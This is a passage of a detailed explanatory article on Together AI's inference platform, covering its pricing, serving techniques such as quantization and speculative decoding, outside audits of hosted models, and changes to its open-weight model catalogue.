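# Together AI's Inference Platform and Its Hosting of Open-Weight Models

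## What does Together AI sell, and what does it cost?

Together AI is a San Francisco company that runs AI models made by other organisations and sells access to them over the internet. Its business relies on open-weight models, whose parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) anyone can download and run under the maker's licence. The company and most of the press call these models "open-source", although they are often released without their training data or code. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and Together AI calculates most of its bills by counting tokens.

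Someone who can download a model for free still needs a machine to run it on. Together AI's price list, *Available models*, includes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Together AI stores each parameter in four bits, a form of compression called quantization, but the weights still take up about 1.2 terabytes. They would fill the memory of fifteen H100s, the 80-gigabyte Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that many hosts use, leaving no room for the text being processed. Together AI's *Pricing* page lists dedicated H100s at $5.49 an hour each, so fifteen would cost about $82 an hour, whether or not anyone sent a prompt. A host can spread that cost over many customers because a GPU can work on many requests at once. The case for paying a host is weaker for a small model that fits on a single GPU, and depends on convenience and how many hours a day the GPU would sit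 idle.

### The company

Vipul Ved Prakash, Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Chris Ré founded Together AI in June 2022. According to *Together AI* (Zhou, 2024), Prakash had earlier founded Topsy, a social-media search company that Apple bought, and the other three were academic computer scientists who had overlapped at Stanford. By June 2023, the company's API, which lets other people's software call the models, had more than 10,000 registrations. Zhou counts more than ten GPU cloud providers among the suppliers of the company's early capacity.

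In July 2026 the company raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, including the new money, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. Aramco Ventures led the round, and Nvidia, whose chips the platform runs on, took part. The previous round, in February 2025, valued the company at $3.3 billion. Prakash said in Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) that investors would separately finance more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

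Together AI announced annual bookings of $1.15 billion alongside its $800 million raise, a figure sometimes misreported as annualised revenue. PYMNTS's *Together AI Raises $800 Million to Scale Cheaper Open-Source Models* and SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026) both take the figure from the company's announcement and call it bookings, though neither defines the term. Bookings usually measure what customers have contracted to spend, while revenue accrues only as the company delivers the service, so the two can differ widely when customers sign long commitments. The company also rents out GPU clusters for training, so the figure should not be read as the size of its inference business.

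Together AI's usage figures also need care. Its *Open, convenient and predictable* (2026) put the company's API traffic at more than 400 trillion tokens a month, up from 30 billion nine months earlier. AAP carried an IBM announcement with the same 400 trillion figure. The 30 billion figure is hard to believe. At $1 per million tokens, which is more than many of its models cost, that traffic would have brought in $30,000 a month, when investors had already valued the company in the billions. The intended figure may have been 30 trillion, in which case traffic grew about thirteenfold.

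### From request to bill

A developer who wants to use GLM-5.3, a chat model from the Chinese company Z.ai, first creates an account and receives an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The developer's program then sends a request over the web. In the sample code in Together AI's *Overview* of its inference products, the request contains little more than a model name and a message. Together AI's software checks the key, splits the text into tokens and sends them to GPUs that already have the model in memory. The model processes many input tokens at a time, then generates the answer one token at a time. Output costs more than input because generating a token takes more GPU time than processing one. After returning the answer, Together AI multiplies the numbers of input and output tokens by the model's rate for each and adds the total to the bill.

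Together AI sells serverless inference, in which customers share hardware that the host manages and pay by usage. According to the company's *Overview* of the service, there is no minimum charge and no guaranteed capacity. At busy times, a request may therefore return an error code, and the program has to wait and try again.

For some customers, the size of the bill depends mainly on cached input. A chat model keeps no memory between requests, so a program holding a long conversation resends the whole history at every turn. If the host has recently processed the same opening text, it can reuse that work, and for many models Together AI bills the reused part at a much lower rate. Caching is automatic. The discount applies only to tokens before the first difference, so a program that puts the current time at the top of its prompt loses the discount on nearly all of it. Together AI does not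 guarantee that a repeated opening will get the discount, because it clears entries from the shared cache as traffic shifts.

These were the serverless rates for five chat models in mid-October 2026, in dollars per million tokens, as Together AI listed them:

| Model (maker) | New input | Cached input | Output |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Alibaba) | 0.17 | no discount | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 0.15 | no discount | 0.60 |
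| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands in a loop. In one turn, an agent running on GLM-5.3 might take in 100,000 tokens of instructions, code and history, of which 90,000 are unchanged from the previous turn. The 10,000 new tokens cost 1.4 cents, the 90,000 cached ones 2.3 cents, and a 2,000-token answer 0.9 cents, for a total of about $0.046. With no cache hit, all 100,000 input tokens are charged at the full rate and the turn costs about $0.149, more than three times as much. Fifty such turns would cost between $2.31 and $7.44, and the customer cannot tell in advance where in that range a session will fall. Keeping the processing inside the United States adds 25 per cent.

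The company markets these rates mainly by comparing them with the prices of closed models. Prakash wrote in the funding post that companies building on open models "routinely achieve 6x to 20x lower costs", while Verdict reported that the company claimed 6x to 60x. List prices allow a rough check of these claims. In July Together AI used Claude Opus 4.8 as its closed model for comparison, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. GLM-5.3 is about 3.6 times cheaper on input and 5.7 times cheaper on output. Kimi K3 is only 1.7 times cheaper on both, and gpt-oss-120b is more than 30 times cheaper. The saving therefore depends mostly on how modest a model the customer can use, and the upper end of the company's range applies to its cheaper models.

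Together AI prices other media in their own units. For image models on its own hardware, it charges by the megapixel. At $0.04 per megapixel, a square image 1,024 pixels wide costs about 4 cents and one 4,096 pixels wide costs about 67 cents. Most image models in the catalogue, however, run at another company. Together AI forwards the request and passes on that company's charge, so the catalogue price for these models is only an estimate.

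### Batch, reserved and dedicated capacity

With serverless inference, the customer chooses a model and Together AI handles everything else. Its other products offer either more control or a lower price in exchange for less control.

Batch processing is for work that can wait. The customer uploads a file of requests, all for the same model, and collects the answers later. Together AI still charges by the token, but it discounts some models by up to half.

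Provisioned throughput, which the company launched in July 2026, reserves capacity for a standard model without giving the customer dedicated hardware. The customer chooses the model and the number of provisioned throughput units (PTUs), and pays $0.05 per unit per minute for at least a month, or about $2,160 per unit over thirty days. The company commits to 99 per cent uptime, which allows about seven hours of outage a month. According to Together AI's *Provisioned throughput* page, customers must buy through the sales team, unused units expire without a refund, and traffic above the reserved amount may go to the serverless pool at serverless prices, with no guarantee.

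Each kind of token uses a unit's capacity at a different rate. On MiniMax M3, one of the two models at launch, one unit covers 138,840 new input tokens a minute, or 694,200 cached ones, or 23,140 output tokens. Ten coding-agent turns a minute of the size above would need 0.72 units for new input, 1.30 for cached input and 0.86 for output, so the customer would have to buy three units, at a total of $0.15 a minute. The same traffic costs about $0.11 a minute at the model's October serverless rates ($0.30, $0.06 and $1.20 per million tokens). Even a fully used unit works out at $0.36 per million new input tokens and $2.16 per million output tokens, which are 20 and 80 per cent above the serverless rates. Customers pay this premium for reliability, though in its July announcement Together AI compared the prices with those of Claude Opus.

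A dedicated endpoint, which the company now calls dedicated model inference, reserves GPUs for one customer. According to Together AI's *Overview* of the product, the customer can choose the model and hardware, set the number of copies (replicas) and how it changes with demand, and split traffic between versions for testing. Dedicated endpoints are also where customers run models they have modified. Together AI charges for every minute that a replica is ready to serve, however many tokens it processes, and charges nothing while the replica is starting up or stopped. An H100 costs $5.49 an hour and the newer B200 costs $8.99. One H100 running continuously costs about $132 a day, or $3,950 over thirty days. Customers who commit to a fixed term pay less, at rates the sales team quotes.

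### When a dedicated GPU pays for itself

Whether a dedicated GPU beats serverless depends on how many tokens the customer can push through it. Take Qwen3.5 9B, with three input tokens for every output token. The serverless price of the mixture is

(3 × $0.17 + 1 × $0.25) ÷ 4 = $0.19 per million tokens,

and an H100 at $5.49 an hour breaks even at 5.49 ÷ 0.19, or about 29 million tokens an hour. That is some 8,000 tokens a second: 6,000 going in and 2,000 coming out.

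The model fits easily on one H100. Vultr's *Qwen3.5 9B* page lists nine billion parameters, which take about nine gigabytes at one byte each. The sample code in Together AI's documentation calls a dedicated copy in that format. Baseten, another host, uses a single H100 to run the four-billion-parameter version at two bytes per parameter, which takes nearly the same amount of memory.

It is less certain that the GPU could sustain 8,000 tokens a second. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so that rate requires about 144 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H100 at nearly a thousand trillion for 16-bit numbers, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the limit, though this estimate leaves out the time spent moving data through memory and the extra work that long prompts cause. SemiAnalysis measured 4,920 tokens a second per GPU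 for a much larger Qwen3.5 model on a newer Nvidia system when each user received 100 tokens a second, and 1,034 when each received 200. Those figures do not apply to a small model on an older chip, but they show how steeply total output falls when each user gets faster replies.

The break-even rate looks reachable for a GPU with a full queue, but not for most customers. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, 2,000 output tokens a second requires forty answers in progress at every moment the customer is paying for. A customer with busy days and quiet nights can stop the replica overnight, but low, steady traffic around the clock will nearly always cost less on serverless. Repetitive prompts favor dedicated endpoints, which cache prompts by default. Serverless has no cached rate for Qwen3.5 9B, so a dedicated GPU can skip work that a serverless customer would pay for in full.

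### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a customer's own data. It often produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained instead of the full model and attached to it when it runs. In the managed version, the customer supplies the data and settings, and Together AI runs the job. Together AI charges by the number of tokens the job processes, according to its AWS Marketplace listing, so three passes over a dataset of ten million tokens count as thirty million. Zhou adds that the rate depends on the model's size.

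Since October 2026, the company has also sold a service it calls post-training. The customer writes the training loop, including the loss function, and Together AI runs the computation on its GPUs and charges by the GPU-minute. According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), several adapters can share one copy of the base model, so a team can compare settings without paying for separate hardware for each one.

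Fine-tuning a model may cost less than running it afterward. Together AI directs customers with fine-tuned models to dedicated endpoints, which it bills by the hour. A team that adapts a small model to its own task pays $3,950 a month for an H100 that runs continuously, instead of a fraction of a dollar per million tokens. It pays less if it can stop the machine for part of the day.

### The cost of switching

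Together AI accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, which many AI programs already use, so a developer can often move a program over by changing the web address, the key and the model name. Makers of other tools rely on this compatibility. For example, the *Qwen3.5 9B* page in the documentation for Pi, a coding agent, describes connecting to Together AI through the generic OpenAI connection with only an address and a key. On 3 November 2026, Together AI added support for two more formats, Anthropic's Messages API and OpenAI's newer Responses API. So far, these work with only a few models, all from Z.ai's GLM family.

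Together Link, a small program in beta since October for macOS and Linux, lets customers keep their existing coding agent. It starts one of six agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and connects it to models on Together AI at the normal serverless rates. By default, a router picks a model for each request. For customers who use Claude Code with an Anthropic key, the router sends the hardest requests to Claude Opus, a closed model. Together AI advertises that Link cuts spending on models by more than half. The price list makes that plausible for routine work, but a team's savings depend on how often the router picks Opus and how often requests hit the cache.

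A shared format lets customers switch models without rewriting their code, but they still need to test the new model on their own tasks, because a prompt tuned for one model may work less well with another. The same compatibility makes it easy to leave Together AI for any other host that accepts the format.

### Prices also rise

Together AI's price for a dedicated H100 fell in 2025 but has since risen most of the way back. In March 2025, the company cut the price by 43 per cent to $3.36 an hour (*On-demand dedicated endpoints*, 2025), which implies an earlier price of about $5.89. It now charges $5.49, 63 per cent more than the reduced price.

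Token prices have also risen for some models. The 2025 post put the break-even for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 127,273 tokens a minute on two H100s, which implies a serverless price of $0.88 per million tokens. By October 2026 the price was $1.04, and the company took the model off serverless shortly afterwards. The price of Kimi K3 rose by 11 per cent on 14 October. LLM Reference's *Qwen3.5-9B on Together AI* (2026), a third-party directory entry from May, lists that model at $0.10 and $0.15. In October the prices were $0.17 and $0.25, so if the entry was accurate, they rose by about two-thirds in five months.

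When prices fall, it is usually through the release of a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined the serverless list on 5 November at $2.00 for input and $10.00 for output, a third less than Kimi K3. But a newer model can also cost more. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Together AI recommends to users of the older V4 Flash costs about twice as much for input and four times as much for output.

The price of GPU time has risen faster than the price of small models' tokens, so dedicated hardware has become harder to justify. In March 2025 the company's break-even point for Llama 3.1 8B was 311,000 tokens a minute per H100. It is now about 480,000 for Qwen3.5 9B, a model of about the same size.

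## How does it serve models fast, and are they the models that were released?

When a GPU generates text, it spends more time reading its memory than calculating. For every token, it has to fetch the weights the model uses for that token and do a little arithmetic with them. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis calculated the resulting speed limit for GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.3, with its weights in four bits. GLM-5 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and those take up about 21 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B200s can read 64 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user. Real servers are much slower, because a GPU runs each token's computation as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and starting and synchronising them takes up much of the time.

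With batching, if 32 customers are waiting for their next token, the GPU can fetch the weights once and use them for all 32. The gain is smaller for a model like GLM-5, because 32 tokens together need more of the parameters than one token does. Each customer also takes up some memory, since the GPU keeps intermediate results for the whole conversation so far. Reusing these results makes the discount on cached input possible. A long new prompt can delay customers whose prompts are mostly in the cache already. Together AI's *Key research and product announcements at the AI Native Conf* (2026) describes sending the two kinds of request to different machines, which let B200 servers handle 35 to 40 per cent more requests a second in the company's test with coding agents.

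Faster kernels also cut memory traffic in the attention step, where a model weighs each token against the ones before it. A simple kernel writes a large table of scores to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory, so it never writes the whole table out. The result is the same apart from rounding. Tri Dao, the method's lead author, is Together AI's chief scientist. The company says the fourth version, written for Nvidia's Blackwell chips such as the B200, runs 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own cuDNN library. The company has released earlier versions as open source, so they give it only a limited lead over other hosts.

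Quantization shrinks the weights by storing each one in fewer bits. Using eight bits instead of sixteen halves the weight data the GPU reads for each token and frees memory for more customers' conversations. At four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, so the software also keeps a scale factor for each small block of weights. Unlike batching and FlashAttention, which don't change the weights, quantization replaces them with approximations.

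### Speculative decoding

Batching does little for a customer who wants one answer sooner. Speculative decoding helps by getting several tokens out of each reading of the large model's weights:

1. A much smaller model, the drafter, proposes the next few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass and computes how likely it would have been to produce each token. With few users, this takes little longer than generating a single token, because the GPU reads most of the same weights either way.
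3. Starting from the left, the software keeps each token that passes a test comparing the two models' probabilities, and stops at the first failure.
4. It replaces the failed token with a corrected one and discards the rest of the draft. If every token passes, the same pass supplies one extra token.

Suppose each of k drafted tokens passes with probability a, independently of the others. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second if the first drafted token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on, so the expected number is

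1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, each pass produces about 3.4 tokens. If the drafter takes 5 per cent of the large model's time for each token, drafting four tokens adds 20 per cent to every pass and reduces the speed-up to 2.8 times. Drafting eight tokens raises it to 3.1. But with an acceptance rate of 0.5, the longer draft lowers the speed-up from 1.6 to 1.4, because the software discards most of the extra tokens. Together AI puts the usual gain at 1.5 to 3 times for predictable work such as code completion.

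In its exact form, the method does not change the large model's output probabilities. Suppose the next token is either "cat" or "dog", and the large model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, while the drafter gives them 80 and 20. The software keeps a drafted token with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability and q is the drafter's, and always keeps it if p is at least q. It therefore keeps "cat" three times in four, so "cat" comes out 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of the time. It always keeps "dog", which the drafter proposes 20 per cent of the time. After a rejection, it draws from the tokens that the drafter gave a lower probability than the large model did. Here that is only "dog", which supplies the missing 20 per cent. The same calculation works for a vocabulary of any size, so a bad drafter slows the service but does not change the probability of any token.

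Quantization rounds the weights, which changes the 60 and 40 per cent themselves, and the host does not check the result against the original model as it runs. If a host combines the two techniques, speculative decoding reproduces the output of the quantized copy.

The guarantee also depends on the host using the exact test. In October 2025, Together AI said of its drafting system that verification preserves the output distribution. Two months later, in a post on its speed rankings, Together AI (2025) listed "adaptive acceptance strategies" among its techniques without defining them. Some versions of speculative decoding gain speed by accepting draft tokens that narrowly fail the exact test, which gives up the guarantee. Together AI's phrase could mean that, or something harmless such as varying the length of the draft.

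### ATLAS

A drafter that predicts tokens well for one customer's legal documents may predict them badly for another's Python code, and a serverless host handles both on the same machines. Together AI's *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* (2025) describes how the company addresses this with two drafters. The larger one, trained on a broad range of text, stays fixed and keeps speed from collapsing when traffic changes. The smaller one keeps learning from live traffic, so during a long coding session it can pick up the names and patterns in the files the customer is editing. At each step, a controller chooses which drafter to use and how many tokens to draft, with more tokens when the drafter's confidence is high.

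The number of drafted tokens matters more on a busy server, where checking tokens that the large model will reject uses computation that could serve other customers. The host learns whether a draft was good only after the large model has checked it. *AdaSpec* (2025), a separate research system, uses the drafter's confidence and the current load to estimate in advance how likely drafted tokens are to be accepted, and sets the draft length for the whole batch.

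On Kimi K2, the company reported about 150 tokens a second without a drafter, more than 270 with the fixed drafter and up to 460 with ATLAS. Its best-known figure is for DeepSeek-V3.1, which went from 105 to 501 tokens a second on four B200s. The conditions for this 4.8-fold gain were favorable, since the server was handling one request at a time and the small drafter had already adapted to prompts from Arena-Hard, the benchmark that supplied the test traffic. The 105 figure is for the model in FP8, the eight-bit format in which DeepSeek released it. The company's first step was to quantize the model further, which accounts for part of the gain.

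Different baselines explain much of the variation in the published speedups. The same post reports a speedup of 2.65 times over "standard decoding", while the conference abstract, *ATLAS*, reports 3.18 times for the same top speed of 500 tokens a second. These figures imply baselines of about 189 and 157 tokens a second, respectively.

ATLAS-2, which Together AI announced in March 2026, keeps training the drafter on accepted and rejected tokens and swaps in new versions without stopping the service. The company claims a further 1.2x speedup on models that already had a good fixed drafter, which is probably a better guide to what an existing customer would notice.

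### Together Compiler

Together AI's engineers used to write many kernels by hand. For one voice-agent company, they wrote a "megakernel" that runs an entire model as a single GPU program, which avoids the starting and stopping that SemiAnalysis blames for lost speed. The time to the first 64 tokens fell from 281 to 77 milliseconds, even though the megakernel ran on an older chip than the customer had been using. The engineers also helped the customer choose a different model architecture, so the speedup did not come from the kernel alone.

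Work like this takes specialists weeks for each combination of model and chip. Together Compiler, which the company launched on 4 November 2026, uses AI coding agents to do it. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) describes how the agents propose kernels, test them and refine the best, going through hundreds of candidates in a run. An engineer must approve every change before it reaches customers. The company says it can deliver higher throughput within 24 hours of a model's release. The self-tuning service is in beta and available only for dedicated deployments.

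Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports 2,118 tokens a second on Llama 3.2 1B with a B200, against 1,649 for the company's hand-written megakernel. A 28 per cent gain over expert work is impressive, but most models that customers pay for are far larger than one billion parameters.

The larger claim, up to 3.7 times more tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X, is harder to judge because new models often run badly on AMD chips at first. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM tuned vLLM, a free inference engine that many hosts use, for MiniMax M3 on the same chip. In SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, output with 32 simultaneous requests rose from 109 to 342 tokens a second per GPU, or 3.1 times. If Together AI's baseline was similarly untuned, other engineers may be able to get most of the same gain, but it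 would take them longer.

### How much faster than other hosts?

Together AI has claimed since its early days to be the fastest. Its *Announcing Together Inference Engine* (2023) reported 117 tokens a second on Llama 2 70B and up to three times the speed of vLLM. For the engine's second version, in July 2024, the company claimed up to 4.5 times the speed of vLLM 0.5.1 on Llama 3. Those ratios are now only of historical interest, since vLLM has improved a great deal and hosts have moved to other chips and models.

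Comparisons between live services are more useful to a customer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, times hosts' APIs from the outside. In December 2025, Together AI cited the firm's charts to claim first place among GPU-based hosts on seven models. The table lists Together AI's reading of those charts alongside its serverless list from mid-October 2026.

| Model | Speed compared with next GPU-based host, December 2025 | Still on serverless, October 2026 |
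| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-235B | more than 2.75 times | no |
| gpt-oss-20b | nearly 2 times | no |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | more than 65% faster | no |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | more than 22% faster | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | more than 13% faster | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | more than 10% faster | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | nearly 10% faster | yes |

Of the seven, only the one with the smallest lead is still on the list. But Together AI's product page, *Serverless Inference*, still advertises "up to 2.75x faster inference", which matches the result for Qwen3-235B. The phrase "GPU-based" excludes hosts such as Groq that build their own chips for inference. One chart in the December post shows Together AI running a DeepSeek model at 314 tokens a second. That is fast, but well below the 501 the company had reported from its own test two months earlier, as one would expect on hardware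 that many customers share.

Together AI was probably among the fastest GPU hosts in late 2025, with a wide lead on a few models. The ranking is little guide to speed on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a buyer should time those models directly, during the hours they expect to use them.

### From Turbo and Lite to today's catalogue

In 2023 the company said its engine achieved its speed without quantization, which it warned "can change the behavior of the model, even if in a modest way". Eight months later it began selling quantized models. Together AI's *Announcing Together Inference Engine 2.0 with new Turbo and Lite endpoints* (2024) offered Llama 3 at three levels of precision. Reference kept the full sixteen bits, Turbo used FP8, and Lite used four-bit integers. For the 8B model, Lite cost a little over half as much as Turbo, and the company acknowledged "a modest compromise in quality".

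For dedicated customers running the 70B model, Turbo on four H100s generated text within 8 per cent of the speed of Reference on eight. To show that Turbo preserved quality, the company ran the 8B model through 17 tasks from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, with 1,000 questions each and three trials. It also used 805 open-ended prompts and two tests of how well the model predicts ordinary text. Turbo closely matched the full-precision version. These were the company's own tests on a small model, though the post described how it ran them.

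Serverless customers no longer get that choice. Together AI's October 2026 catalogue lists each chat model once, with a column for its format. Of the twenty models, eight use some form of four-bit storage, five use FP8, and seven, including Kimi K3, have no format listed. None is listed at sixteen bits. Only Llama 3.3 70B still has "Turbo" in its name. GLM-5.3 uses half as many bits as that model but has no format label in its name.

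Some models are released in a low-precision format, so a low-precision listing does not always mean that the host has altered the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in MXFP4, a four-bit format, and Together AI lists it in that format. DeepSeek released V3, R1 and V3.1 in FP8 and its V4 chat models in a mixture of FP4 and FP8, so a four-bit listing for V4 need not mean that Together AI compressed the model. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in sixteen bits, so the FP8 copy is a conversion. Together AI's FP4 version of MiniMax M3 also appears to be a conversion, because the vLLM engineers ran the model with eight-bit weights. For most of the other four-bit entries, the catalogue does not show whether the maker, Nvidia or Together AI compressed the model.

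Together AI does convert many weights itself. In the December 2025 post, it said it tests which parts of a model are most sensitive to rounding and keeps those at higher precision. It called the result "effectively lossless in practice" but, unlike in the 2024 announcement, gave no accuracy figures. The claim may well be true on average, since careful four-bit compression often lowers standard benchmark scores only slightly. An average is a less reliable guide for customers with unusual tasks, such as working with long documents in a less common language.

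### Outside audits

Anyone with the released weights can in principle check a host's copy by running the same prompts through both. Chat models choose words partly at random, so two identical copies will give different answers, and the auditor has to compare many answers statistically. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin describe a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected answers from commercial APIs and from the reference weights of Llama models, using prompts drawn from Wikipedia, coding problems and ordinary chat, and measured how much the two sets differed, position by position. They tested 31 API endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something measurably different from Meta's weights.

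That count covers several hosts, so it does not show how Together AI, which Liang co-founded, performed. A host can also fail the test without deceiving anyone. One that openly sells an FP8 version would fail, and one with a mistake in its settings might. The Llama versions in the study are no longer on Together AI's serverless list.

A host that wanted to cheat could look for test-like prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to spot because it sends each prompt to the API only once and can use ordinary questions from real users. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with the reference model, then ranks the API's answer among them by how predictable its words are. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly if the models match and unevenly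 if the API is serving a quantized copy. The test was better than the 2024 method at detecting a four-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On five models behind live commercial APIs, its results largely agreed with those of the older tests.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by contrast, found that tests that see only text struggle to detect quantization. Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, were much more useful for detecting it, although a host's batching can also shift them slightly. The two papers are compatible if detection depends heavily on the test and the number of samples, but passing a text-only test does not prove that a host has not changed the weights.

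Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, checks other companies' deployments of its models with its Kimi Vendor Verifier, which *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites among existing audits. The first version, for Kimi K2, focused on tool calls, the structured requests an agent uses to run a search or edit a file. It checked whether a hosted copy called a tool when Moonshot's own copy did, and whether the call was correctly formed. This suits agents because a malformed call can stop the program, while a slightly different sentence is usually harmless.

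Other proposals would require the host to prove what it ran. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests secure hardware that can certify which weights it has loaded. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use cryptographic checks on a small random share of requests, which can also catch a host that bills for too many tokens. The checks reduced throughput by less than 1 per cent in their experiments, a small enough slowdown that a host could adopt such a scheme if customers asked for it.

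For now, auditing is cheapest for small models, which need it least. Someone who doubts Together AI's copy of Qwen3.5 9B can run the original on one H100 for $5.49 an hour. The sixteen-bit weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B alone would fill sixty H100s, which cost about $330 an hour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin had the same problem with the largest Llama model they tested. They could not run the released weights, so they could only compare the hosts with one another.

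## Which open models does it carry, and for how long?

Few developers can run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, so most can use it only once a host serves it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). At four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can download in about 19 minutes, but turning those files into a reliable API takes longer.

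The host first needs an inference engine (the program that loads and runs the weights) that supports the new model's design. Labs often help add this support. Meta released Muse Spark Open with kernels for SGLang, a free engine that competes with vLLM, and Tencent published instructions for running its Hy4 model on both. The host then picks a precision, converts the weights if necessary and sets up the chat template, which marks where the user's text ends and the model's answer begins. A wrong template may make answers worse without causing an error message, so the host has to test its copy, ideally against the maker's own API. It also has to find enough GPUs for the first day's traffic.

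Labs have good reason to arrange hosts in advance, because interest in a new model is usually highest at release and developers who try a badly configured copy may blame the model. Moonshot AI also gives hosts some public warning by opening its own API before it releases the weights. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) dates Kimi K3's release to 16 July, eleven days before the weights appeared. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that K3's successor reached Moonshot's API on 23 October with a promise of weights by 4 November. During such a gap, a host can study how the model behaves even without the weights.

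### What "launch partner" can mean

A host may call itself a launch partner because the lab named it in the release announcement, because the lab gave it the weights early, or because it was serving the model on release day. Anyone can check the announcement, but outsiders usually have to infer early access from the timing. Serving a model on release day requires no agreement with the lab.

The best-documented case is Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Together AI among seven API platforms offering the model on the day of the announcement, and again in a shorter list of "hosted inference partners". Together AI's changelog shows the model on serverless the same day, in a four-bit format and with a context of about a million tokens. Together AI very probably had the weights before the release, since it would be difficult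 to prepare and test a model with 816 billion parameters within hours of first seeing it.

The changelog lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as available for post-training on 4 November and on serverless a day later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the public release on 5 November. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised weights "in the coming days", and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported their release on 20 November. Together AI has announced that Hy4 is live on its platform, but the post is undated.

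| Model (maker) | Weights released | On serverless | Lag in days | What the evidence supports |
| :- | :- | :- | -: | :- |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (Alibaba) | 22 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 3 | Hosted soon after release |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 | Served on release day |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 0 | Served on release day, early access likely |
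| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 0 | Named by Meta, early access very likely |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 or 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 0 or 1 | Served at or just after release |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 20 November 2026 | Undated | Unknown | Hosted |

The changelog begins in July 2025, too late to date the arrival of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral or DeepSeek-R1.

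Together AI adds some models days after their release. If the dates in the names of some DeepSeek models are release dates, three of its 2026 models took one to four days to reach serverless. GLM-5.3 arrived on 28 August, ten days after the release date Lambert gives, although Z.ai may have published the weights some time after the release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

### From Llama to Qwen

Of the 20 chat models in Together AI's mid-October catalogue, 14 came from Chinese developers: six from Alibaba, three each from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and one each from MiniMax and Moonshot AI. The other six came from American companies, and one of those was a small experimental model from Together AI itself. Applying the changelog's additions and the scheduled removals up to 6 November brings the total to 21, still with 14 from Chinese developers. Hy4 would add another if it is on serverless.

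Together AI no longer offers any Llama or Mixtral chat models on serverless. It removed Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, in April 2026, and Llama 3.3 70B, the last of Meta's Llama models there, on 22 October. It still carries Meta's newer Muse models.

The shift follows the supply of strong open models. A host that wanted to offer the strongest ones in late 2026 had to carry mostly Chinese models. Lambert wrote in October that, without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the two releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro then widened it again somewhat. Willison reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

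The catalogue has also become much shorter. Together AI's *Deprecations* page lists nearly 90 models that the company removed on 22 August 2024. They included Llama 2, Code Llama, the company's own RedPajama models, small Qwen models, image generators and dozens of variants that hobbyists and academics had fine-tuned. A shared GPU earns money only when it is busy, so a host has little reason to keep a model that few customers use. Today's list favours a small number of large, recent models.

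Some of the models on that list may not be open. Together AI scheduled Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B for removal from serverless on 4 November and recommends Qwen3.7 Max as its replacement, but Alibaba did not release the weights of earlier models in the Max series. A customer who chose the larger model because its weights were public should check the replacement's licence before switching.

### How a model leaves

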